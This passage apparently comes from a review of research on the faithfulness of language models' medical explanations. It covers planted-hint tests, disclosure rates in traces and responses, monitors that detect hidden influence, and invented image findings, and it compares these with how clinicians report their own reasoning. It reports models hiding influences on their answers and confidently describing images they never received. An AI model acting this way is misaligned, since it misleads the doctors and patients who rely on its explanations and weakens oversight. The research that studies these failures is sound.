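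The smallest model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ("R1-14B"). The second was gpt-oss-120b ("OSS-120B"), a larger model from OpenAI. Both are open-weight and show their full reasoning traces. The third was GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model that shows only its response.

| | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the targeted wrong answer with no hint | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Chose it after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
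| Chose it after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response mentioned the fabricated evidence | 90% | 46% | 48% |
| Response mentioned the bare assertion | 27% | 7% | 13% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the fabricated evidence, although the assertion gave no medical reason for them to change their answers. GPT-5.4 followed both less often than the other two models did, but its accuracy still fell from 78% to 44% after a false assertion.

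Chance explains little of this. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 444 questions that R1-14B had answered correctly and asked them again without a hint. The model chose the targeted wrong option only 5% of the time, compared with 69% after fabricated evidence and 86% after an assertion.

The effect of a hint varied widely with its supposed source. GPT-5.4 chose the targeted answer 71 percentage points more often when an assertion was attributed to an authority, 53 points more often when it had no source, and only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. The benchmark assigned each question a single source, so differences between the questions could account for part of the gap. Even so, the results suggest that a wrong statement in a guideline or discharge note is more dangerous than a patient's mistaken theory.

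To measure disclosure, Linzmayer and Elhadad used 1,153 questions in which the hint had no named source and the fabricated evidence was a false interpretation of a finding in the case. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reasoning trace and visible response mentioned the hint, and it agreed with a human reader on 97 of 100 texts. Depending on the model and the kind of hint, 81% to 98% of reasoning traces mentioned it, compared with 7% to 90% of visible responses.

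These ranges include cases in which the model rejected the hint. For a measure closer to the standard hint test, the percentages below are calculated from counts in the paper's appendix and cover only answers that matched the planted option. For those answers, 88% of R1-14B's traces and 98% of OSS-120B's mentioned the hint. Among the responses, 58% of R1-14B's, 38% of OSS-120B's and 36% of GPT-5.4's mentioned it. A doctor who saw only the response would have missed the hint's influence on most of these answers from OSS-120B and GPT-5.4.

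The traces disclosed far more than those Chen and colleagues studied. The type of hint may be one reason, since Linzmayer and Elhadad put theirs in a plain sentence at the end of the question, which is easier to discuss than a visual pattern or metadata. Ji and colleagues' results also varied widely with the type of hint, so a disclosure rate from one test is a poor guide to how often a model will disclose another kind of influence.

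The standard for counting a mention also differed between the two kinds of hint. A text counted as mentioning fabricated evidence if it repeated the false claim, even if it presented the claim as the model's own knowledge, but it counted as mentioning an assertion only if it referred to the suggestion itself. This difference may explain some of the gap between them in the table. A response that presents the five-day threshold as a fact gives the doctor something to check, but it does not reveal that the claim came from a note in the record.

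### What an omission proves

When a response did not mention a bare assertion, the model had usually chosen the planted answer, but when a response did not mention fabricated evidence, the model usually had not. R1-14B chose the planted answer in 88% of the responses that did not mention an assertion and 9% of those that did not mention fabricated evidence. The corresponding figures were 72% and 15% for OSS-120B, and 61% and 2% for GPT-5.4. A doctor reading a single response does not know whether the record contained either kind of hint, so the lack of a mention provides little reassurance.

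If the hint changed the model's answer, an explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete. The stated reasons may still have affected the answer, and the model may not have been hiding anything. Doctors, too, can leave out a bias because they are unaware of it.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have read too much into such omissions. In their own hint tests of three small models on general-knowledge and science questions, at least 80% of the explanations failed. They give three reasons why many of these explanations might still be faithful.

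They start from the need to compress explanations, which justifies leaving out minor influences but is a weaker reason to leave out a hint that reversed the answer. The responses in Linzmayer and Elhadad's study also could have fit another clause, and OSS-120B had usually mentioned the hint in its trace just before responding.

Zaman and Srivastava then tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more opportunities. They decided against forcing the models to write longer explanations, which might have produced unnatural text. They generated 128 samples per question instead, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint:

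faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of samples that switched, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The final score is the average over all questions.

For hints attributed to a professor, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 with 16 explanations. The other two small models improved but stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, extra explanations made hardly any difference for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions of the professor's opinion come from incompleteness, because an unfaithful model would not start mentioning the hint when given more attempts.

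That conclusion does not follow from the numbers, because the different curves could simply reflect different rates of disclosure. If a model mentions a hint in a random 13% of its explanations, the chance that at least one of 16 will mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. If the model almost never mentions a hint, the curve stays flat. A doctor normally reads one explanation, not 16, and at the 13% rate that one would probably omit the hint.

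The automatic judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected 31% of the real ones. One false detection in 16 attempts is enough for a question to count as disclosed. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether these errors affected other parts of their analysis but don't report such a check for this result.

Length limits might still matter in other studies. Afolabi and colleagues capped Claude's output at 300 tokens, but Claude was the only model that mentioned the study's wrong hints, so the cap can't explain why the other two didn't. The prompt is a more likely constraint, because it asked all three models for only two to four sentences of reasoning.

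### How an unmentioned hint can act through the text

The third argument is stronger. A hint can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer, without the text ever mentioning the hint. To separate this route from the hint's direct effect, Zaman and Srivastava combined questions and reasoning from different runs. Let *x* be the original question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* be the reasoning written without the hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning written with it, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer:

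Direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

For the direct effect, the model gets the hint but has to answer from reasoning written without it. For the indirect effect, it gets reasoning shaped by the hint, but not the hint itself. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. With hints in metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. The reasoning these models wrote in response to the professor's opinion therefore affected their answers, even when it never mentioned the professor.

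Linzmayer and Elhadad used a similar method, *transplant resampling*, on medical questions. They chose 40 traces in which R1-14B reached the planted answer without mentioning the hint, 20 for each kind of hint. All came from questions where the hint had raised the rate of the planted answer by more than 20 percentage points. They then processed each trace as follows:

1. They cut the trace at regular points, four sentences apart.
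2. They placed the part before each cut after the same question, with the hint removed.
3. They had the model continue from there to an answer, 30 times per cut.
4. They recorded how often it gave the planted answer.

The model no longer saw the hint, so only the transplanted text could make the planted answer more likely. The planted answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the hint was fabricated evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The researchers suggest that fabricated evidence shapes the reasoning early, while a bare assertion mostly affects it near the conclusion.

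The difference in timing is tentative. Models tend to commit to an answer toward the end of their reasoning, and the study did not include ordinary traces for comparison. The 40 traces also come from one small model and are unusual, because most of the model's altered answers came with a trace that mentioned the hint. Still, they show that a hint can change an answer through medical reasoning that never mentions it.

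Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that an omission does not make the written reasoning irrelevant. But the reasoning can pass on an influence without showing where it came from. For example, a mistaken note might lead a model to give more weight to every finding that favors a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The model's explanation may correctly list the findings that led to the diagnosis, but a doctor could not tell from it that the note had affected their weight. By Barez and colleagues' definition, that explanation is still unfaithful because it leaves out a factor that changed the answer.

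### Catching the influence with a monitor

An explanation that does not mention a hint may still contain signs of the hint's influence, such as a conclusion that the findings don't support. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether a *monitor*, the small model GPT-4.1 mini, could detect these signs. They gave it the question without the hint, along with either the trace or the response, and had it rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer.

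The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of answers to questions without hints. They tried the monitor first with general instructions and then with a list of warning signs, such as deference to a source that does not appear in the case. The table gives the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor caught.

| What the monitor read | General instructions | With warning signs |
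|---|---|---|
| OSS-120B's trace | 46% | 78% |
| R1-14B's trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B's response | 18% | 32% |
| OSS-120B's response | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4's response | 11% | 19% |

The best result was 78% from a trace and 32% from a response. Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the list of warning signs after studying the same data, so the figures in the last column are probably too high for new cases. With general instructions, OSS-120B's trace was still much more revealing than any response, but R1-14B's trace was no more revealing than its response. Access to a trace may therefore help a lot with one model and little with another. A hospital using GPT-5.4 can check only the response, because OpenAI withholds the trace.

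The monitor also saw a clean copy of the case, which a hospital's monitor might not have, so a claim that came from the hint would stand out as unsupported. If a false statement is already in the patient's record, a monitor that reads the same record may accept it too. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that this makes their detection rates for fabricated evidence closer to an upper limit.

A monitor that catches 78% of the diagnoses changed by misleading information could still produce mostly false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 diagnoses were changed, it would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 50 others. At a stricter threshold with a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate reported for OSS-120B's trace is 65%, so the monitor would catch 6 or 7 and wrongly flag about 10.

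For every model, type of text and set of instructions, the monitor was better at recognizing influenced answers when the text mentioned the hint. It was therefore weakest on the cases that a human reader would also find hardest. With warning signs, its AUC on OSS-120B's traces was 0.95 when they mentioned the hint and 0.77 when they did not, although the second group had only 29 traces.

### Findings from images that are not there

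Some exam questions refer to a picture that the model never receives. Linzmayer and Elhadad found such references in 590 of their 8,627 questions. A doctor would ask for the missing picture, but a model may describe it anyway. Its explanation then cites evidence the model never received. This is the opposite of the fault that the hint test checks for, in which an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer.

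*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions about nonexistent images. The questions covered 20 categories, from medicine to geography, and one asked what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in benchmarks, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these, and their rates may be different.

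The invented findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, and common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could report a cancer and describe its appearance. That explanation would be misleading even if the invented description influenced the answer, because the diagnosis could not have come from the image.

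A model can also answer correctly without using the image. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. Guessing accounts for some of this, since one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, but patterns in the wording also helped. The researchers trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

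A model's confidence may not reveal that a change to the image has affected its answers. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions with the medical image removed, replaced with a black square, or swapped for an unrelated medical image. The models' average confidence was about 0.79 with no image or a black one, and 0.90 with an unrelated one. Yet the share of "yes" answers fell from 49% with the real image to about 30% with a black or unrelated one.

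Researchers can also swap the image to check whether a model's visual claims bear on its answer. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model 400 medical questions, first with the right image and then with a random one from the same benchmark. Between 68% and 74% of the explanations described something in the image. In 38% to 43% of all cases, the model gave such a description and chose the same answer with both images.

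Zafar and colleagues call this "hallucinated visual reasoning", but the measure probably overstates the problem, because the correct answer to a question such as whether the liver looks normal can be the same for two different patients. Their comparison between versions of the model is more informative. Further training on medical images and questions, with rewards for correct answers, raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% but lowered the share of answers that changed with the image from 48.2% to 39.8%. Training for accuracy alone may therefore have made the model rely more on the wording of the questions, although an accuracy gain of about two points on 400 questions could be chance.

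In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) changed the text and images of chest X-ray questions, including by planting hints. They scored six models' explanations on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether the explanation credits what influenced the answer) and how appropriate the stated confidence was. Commercial models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-weight models 1.4%, even though some of the open-weight models matched them on accuracy. Four radiologists checked the scoring method and agreed with it strongly on attribution, moderately on fidelity and weakly on confidence, so the attribution scores are the most reliable of the three.

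Moll and colleagues found that hints in the text changed the explanations more than hints in the image did. They also found that a model could acknowledge a planted hint without basing its explanation on the X-ray. For example, it might report that the referral letter suggested pneumonia and then describe a shadow that the X-ray does not show.

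## Whether an explanation predicts the model's next diagnosis

A doctor who reads a model's explanation will form expectations about how the model will handle the next patient. If the model cites a patient's young age as a reason for ruling out heart disease, the doctor can guess that the answer might change for someone older. *Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the same model's answers to similar cases. Researchers can test it without planting a hint or editing the written reasoning.

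### How to measure the gain

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two measures for language models' explanations. *Precision* is how often an observer who has read the explanation correctly predicts the model's answers in new cases, and *generality* is how wide a range of new cases the explanation lets the observer predict. But precision can make an explanation look better than it is. If a model gives the same diagnosis to most patients with similar cases, an observer who always predicts "same as before" will usually be right without reading the explanation.

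Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much the explanation improves the predictions. An observer sees one patient's record, the model's answer and a second, similar record, and predicts the model's answer for the second patient. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is:

NSG = (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

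The denominator is the largest improvement possible. In an invented example, observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 78% with it. The gain is 8 percentage points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 8/30, or about 27%. An NSG of 100% means the explanation made every prediction correct, zero means it did not help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

### Predicting answers about real patients

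Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In the three medical datasets, the model has to say whether a patient has heart disease, whether a woman has diabetes, or whether a patient's breast cancer has come back. The other four cover income, employees who leave their jobs, bank marketing, and dilemmas about self-driving cars.

Both medical records in a pair come from real data and differ in at most two items. Inventing the second record can produce an impossible patient. When the team tried an earlier method that changes one item at a time, they got a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

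Five language models acted as the observers. The table shows their average results for five of the 18 models, including those with the lowest and highest NSG.

| Model explained | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
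| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, but even the best explanations removed only about a third of the observers' errors. The smallest models' explanations helped least. Beyond a modest size, larger models' explanations were not reliably more helpful.

Diabetes had the highest average NSG of the seven datasets, at 42.8%, and the car dilemmas had the lowest, at 6.0%. Heart disease and breast cancer fell between them. The medical results also varied by model. For Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model, the breast cancer explanations produced no clear gain.

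A predictable diagnosis can still be wrong. The explanations helped observers predict the models' heart disease answers, even though the accuracy of those answers was close to chance. Depending on the model, only 48% to 61% were correct.

For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also found that the visible explanation was more useful for predicting the model's answers than the reasoning trace, although the trace was more than five times as long. They suggest this was because the prompt asked the model to name the factors that influenced it, and because observers may struggle to find what matters in a long trace. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, by contrast, planted hints appeared much more often in traces than in responses. A hospital that cannot see the trace may therefore lose little accuracy when predicting the model's answers in ordinary cases, but it will still miss many signs of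 misleading information.

For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", which is a little too strong because the observers would have predicted some of these cases wrongly without the explanation. In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and it objected on principle to swerving. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In the breast cancer dataset, explanations were 1.8 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy.

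### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help predict the model's next diagnosis only because it contains useful facts about heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements achieved an NSG of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanations, so they provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

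Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension questions. A chain of thought from Llama-3-8B improved an observer's predictions of that model's own answers by 24.0 percentage points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the improvement evidently comes from information about the task, which another model can supply equally well.

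A model's own explanation still had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, depending on the model family. Among individual datasets, the advantage was largest for breast cancer (4.6 points), and it was 4.0 points for heart disease. Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's decisions that outsiders cannot get from its answers. But it could have a simpler cause. If a model has learned to associate heart disease strongly with age, that association will shape both its diagnoses and its explanations, so the two will tend to match even if the model has no access to its own computation.

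In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged access more directly. They trained two small models on identical data about how one of them responded to edited prompts, then had both predict the effects of new edits. The model predicting its own behavior did no better than the other. The result was the same when they reversed the roles.

### How an explanation can predict without describing the computation

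Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies diagnoses from similar cases and explains them from textbooks. Suppose it diagnoses diabetes and cites a rule about blood glucose. Doctors used much the same rule to diagnose the patients in the training data, so the rule and the copied diagnosis usually agree. An observer who applies the rule will predict most of the model's answers, even though the model never used it. The predictions will fail for patients where the rule and the copied diagnosis disagree, and these may be the unusual patients for whom a doctor most wants to know how the model works.

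An explanation can also help by correcting the observer's errors. When the model gave the second patient the same answer as the first, Mayne and colleagues' observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, and in 12% to 20% with them. Any persuasive argument for the first answer might have a similar effect, because it would give the observer a reason to expect the model to give that answer again.

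These results are compatible with the perturbation tests in which models often kept their answers after researchers altered the written reasoning. Those tests check whether the text helped cause the answer, whereas simulatability depends on how much a reader can learn from the text about the model's behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rationale about preeclampsia came too late to affect its answer, but a doctor could still use it to predict what the model would ask about a similar patient. The results are also compatible with low disclosure rates, because Mayne and colleagues planted no hints that their observers needed to know about.

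### Comparing the concepts cited with the concepts that mattered

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, checked the content of explanations more directly. They took 30 MedQA questions about patients and had GPT-4o list the concepts in each one, such as the patient's vital signs. GPT-4o then rewrote the question with one concept removed at a time. Each of the three models they tested answered every version 50 times. The effect of a concept *C* on the answer to case *x* is:

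Effect(*C*) = *D*KL( *P*(*Y* | *x* without *C*) ‖ *P*(*Y* | *x*) )

*P*(*Y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives each possible answer *Y* to the case. *D*KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The researchers also measured how often the model's explanations implied that each concept had influenced the answer.

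The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures. A score near 1 means the model most often cites the concepts with the largest effects. A score near zero means the two measures are unrelated, and a negative score means the model tends to cite the concepts with the smallest effects.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals are wide because there were only 30 questions. The results suggest some relationship between what these models cited and what affected their answers, but they don't show which model was the most faithful.

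One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, calls herself fat, and refuses intravenous fluid and meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept (an effect of 0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. Claude's score for this question was −0.27, although the interval includes zero.

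The small effects are weak evidence against the explanation because several findings suggest a severe eating disorder, and removing one leaves the others, as in the redaction tests. The omission is stronger evidence, since overlapping findings can mask a concept's effect but cannot easily create one. However, GPT-4o may have changed more than the patient's mental status when it rewrote the question, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes made mistakes.

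### Longer cases and open-ended answers

The medical records in Mayne and colleagues' study contain only 8 to 13 items, and each question has two possible answers. A doctor may instead give a model several pages of notes and ask for a list of possible diagnoses.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write free-text answers to questions from a Taiwanese health website and explain its advice. They then generated new questions with the same key patient details and checked how much of the advice in the explanation reappeared in the new answers. Between 51% and 59% did, depending on the type of explanation. When the model explained how it summarized news articles, the figure was 81% to 89%.

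The medical figures are rough because only 52 of the 90 new questions contained all the necessary details, and GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided only 57% of the medical explanations into separate points for checking. The study also had no comparison without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

Karvonen and colleagues did make that comparison for surprising behavior and mistakes in mostly everyday conversations. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five observers predict how a change to the prompt would affect the behavior. Training the models to write more specific explanations helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest, because many of the specific claims were wrong. The researchers chose these cases because the behavior was unexpected, so the explanations may have been less useful than they would be for routine behavior.

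In one of their examples, a model that had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 picked *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its stated reason was the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only 4 times in 30. The order of a list of possible diagnoses might influence a model in the same way without appearing in its explanation.

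### People as observers

Language models may be better than doctors at using another model's explanation, or they may have more to gain from it. Among Mayne and colleagues' observer models, the two strongest improved by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 or 12. The gap is smaller after normalization but remains, with a normalized gain (NSG) of about 23% or 24% for the two strongest and 33% to 36% for the others.

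*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a study in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In a larger set of tests, two language models made the predictions instead, and explanations improved their results by an average of about 15 and 31 points.

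The volunteers were not predicting diagnoses, and doctors could use their medical knowledge to get more from an explanation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people benefit from explanations as much as language models do. An explanation could make a doctor more confident about what the model will do next without much improving the doctor's predictions.

### Answers that vary from run to run

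A model can give different answers to the same record on different runs. If it answers yes 60% of the time, an observer's best strategy is to always predict yes, which will be wrong 40% of the time however faithful the explanation is. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. It adds that a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer.

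Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per record in their main experiment, so some of the observers' errors must come from variation in the model's answers. They ran two models repeatedly and calculated that an ideal observer, who always predicted the model's most common answer, would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual observers reached 35.6% and 34.9%, so variable answers explain only part of the shortfall.

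The objection is more serious for an individual patient. If a doctor predicts the model's answer wrongly, the explanation may have been unfaithful, or the model may have been close to undecided. Running the case several times would help distinguish these possibilities. A faithful explanation of an unstable answer should include the fact that the decision was close. Mayne and colleagues say they never see this, although their appendix quotes a partial exception, in which GPT-5.2 called its choice in a car dilemma arbitrary.

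## How clinicians recognize a disease and how well they can report it

Doctors often think of a diagnosis before they have gathered most of the evidence they will later give for it. In the 1970s, Elstein and colleagues asked physicians and students to think aloud while examining people trained to play patients. As Schmidt and Mamede recount in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (2020), the physicians came up with one or a few hypotheses early, then looked for information to confirm or refute them. Students did the same, but the physicians' hypotheses were better. Doing well on one case did not predict doing well on another, even within a specialty. Expertise therefore seems to depend more on knowledge of particular diseases than on general reasoning skill.

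### Recognition from past patients

Much of clinicians' knowledge of disease takes the form of *illness scripts*, mental outlines of who tends to get a disease, how it develops and what signs it produces. A few findings can activate a script, which brings the disease to mind and suggests what else to look for. Experienced doctors also remember individual patients, and these memories affect later diagnoses.

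Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, ran three experiments on skin disorders. Medical residents and general practitioners (GPs) chose each diagnosis from a list that always included the correct one. Having seen an earlier case of the same disease helped them more if the two cases looked alike. Any earlier case of the disease could have reminded them of its name, so the extra benefit must have come from the resemblance. The effect was still present two weeks later. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, reported its size as a 10% to 15% difference in accuracy.

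Schmidt and Mamede cite an experiment by Hatala and colleagues in which similarity to an earlier case influenced doctors' diagnoses even when the shared detail was medically irrelevant, such as the patient's occupation. A doctor would be unlikely to give that detail as a reason, so the doctor's explanation would probably be incomplete in the same way as a model's explanation that omits a planted hint that influenced its answer.

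Doctors' mistakes also suggest that they do not diagnose mainly by applying rules. According to *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* (1997), about 40% of the errors that residents, GPs and dermatologists made were on typical pictures of a disease, where textbook rules should work best. Experts could predict only 11% to 60% of their colleagues' errors. If the experts and their colleagues had all been applying the same rules, the experts should have been better at predicting where those rules would fail.

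### Diagnosis at a glance

Radiologists can sometimes tell that an image is abnormal before they have had time to search it. In 1975, Kundel and Nodine showed X-rays to experienced radiologists for 200 milliseconds. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* reports that the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities.

The 70% means little without the rate of false alarms, because someone who called every film abnormal would notice 100%. Researchers therefore use a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

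*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of abnormal images that a reader calls abnormal, and *F* is the share of normal images that the reader calls abnormal. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0. Kundel and Nodine's radiologists scored about 1. At that score, a reader who catches 70% of abnormal images also flags about 32% of normal ones.

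Later researchers showed 55 radiologists mammograms for 250 milliseconds to two seconds each. Half the images contained subtle signs of cancer, and the radiologists rated how abnormal each one seemed. Their *d*′ was again about 1, while people without medical training did no better than chance at the shortest exposure.

Fifteen of the radiologists also had to mark the abnormality on a blank outline of the breasts. Even when they had correctly rated a mammogram as abnormal, they marked the right place only 15% of the time, which was no better than chance. They were no more accurate when they were more confident. Specialists who examine cells under a microscope had the same difficulty with cervical smears. These experts could truthfully report that something looked wrong, but they could not say what or where it was.

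Clinicians may sometimes have no specific finding to report. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) gave 23 radiologists a brief look at mammograms from women whose cancer doctors found only at a later screening. The radiologists could detect abnormality before any overt sign of cancer appeared. A radiologist who justified that impression by describing a lump would have given a false explanation, even if the impression was useful.

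These first impressions are weak evidence for a diagnosis. Expert radiologists reach a *d*′ of 2.5 to 3.0 with normal viewing time. The impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second on two occasions, and only 13 rated the images consistently enough to meet the minimum standard for reliability. In ordinary practice, the first impression may matter mainly because it guides the search that follows. Kundel and colleagues found that radiologists viewing mammograms looked directly at two-thirds of cancers within the first second.

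### Fast and slow thinking

*Dual-process theory* divides reasoning into two types. Type 1 is fast, effortless and largely unconscious, and works by association. Type 2 is slow and deliberate, and applies rules. In diagnosis, Type 1 would supply the hypotheses and Type 2 would check them. This suggests that doctors could describe the checking but not the recognition.

The two types are hard to separate in practice. Brooks and colleagues varied how doctors made each diagnosis, from giving a quick first impression to arguing for alternatives before choosing. The effect of similar earlier cases did not depend on the method. A doctor can therefore argue carefully for and against several diseases while the memory of a similar patient still influences the choice.

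Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found signs that 12 medical students used both similarity and analysis to diagnose skin conditions. The students did better when they relied on similarity, whereas residents had done better with an analytic strategy. How much a person uses each process evidently depends on training and instructions.

In *Diagnosing intuition*, Lanzirotti (2025) argues against the division on philosophical grounds. She says that experts spend years absorbing rules and concepts, so an impression that feels immediate already has those concepts built into it. This fits what Schmidt and Mamede report about medical training. When asked to explain a case of heart valve infection, students went step by step from a contaminated syringe to the symptoms, while experts used the concept of sepsis. Indirect tests suggest that experts still draw on the underlying biology without mentioning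 it. Their short explanations therefore leave out some of the knowledge behind the diagnosis without misstating it.

### Access to the causes of a judgment

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers picked which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the far-right pair 40% of the time and the far-left pair 12% of the time. No shopper gave position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked. The language model that gave "popularity" as its reason for choosing a television show similarly failed to report the influence of the list's order.

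Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what usually causes a judgment. Shoppers believe they choose stockings for quality, so they give quality as their reason. In support, Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who guessed at the causes tended to give the same reasons as the participants. On this theory, a person's account is correct whenever the general belief happens to fit the case. This matters for doctors because medical training gives them much better beliefs about why a set of findings points to a disease than shoppers have about why they choose stockings.

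The psychologists Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how researchers ask for it. People who think aloud during a task voice thoughts they are already having, without needing to work out what caused them. People who explain themselves afterwards may have forgotten what they were thinking and infer it instead. Asking for reasons during the task can also change how people do it.

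Ericsson and Simon accepted that recognition happens too quickly to involve conscious intermediate steps. If a doctor examining a patient says, "This could be a clot in the lung, so I'll ask about recent surgery," the remark is good evidence of which disease the doctor was considering and why the question came next, but it doesn't show what brought the clot to mind.

In experiments with artificial grammars, people learn to recognize strings of letters that follow hidden rules, such as "p is always followed by c". Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, notes that how well people recognize the strings is only loosely related to how well they can state the rules. With long practice, they can describe some of the rules, but newcomers who rely on those descriptions do worse than the people who wrote them. Explicit knowledge works better when the rules are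 few or obvious. By analogy, a doctor should find it easier to explain a diagnosis based on one blood test than one based on a patient's general appearance.

### Doctors thinking aloud

Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, recorded 20 Swedish GPs as they thought aloud about six vignettes describing real patients. Each vignette appeared on a computer screen in six stages, and at the end the GP decided whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers coded which cue each statement referred to and whether it favored the drug.

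The GPs disagreed widely. Depending on the patient, between 0 and 17 of the 20 GPs prescribed the drug. Some treated a patient's smoking as a reason to prescribe, and others treated it as a reason not to. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, but a GP may think it more important for the patient to quit. A list of the cues each GP had considered would not have shown whether smoking counted for or against prescribing.

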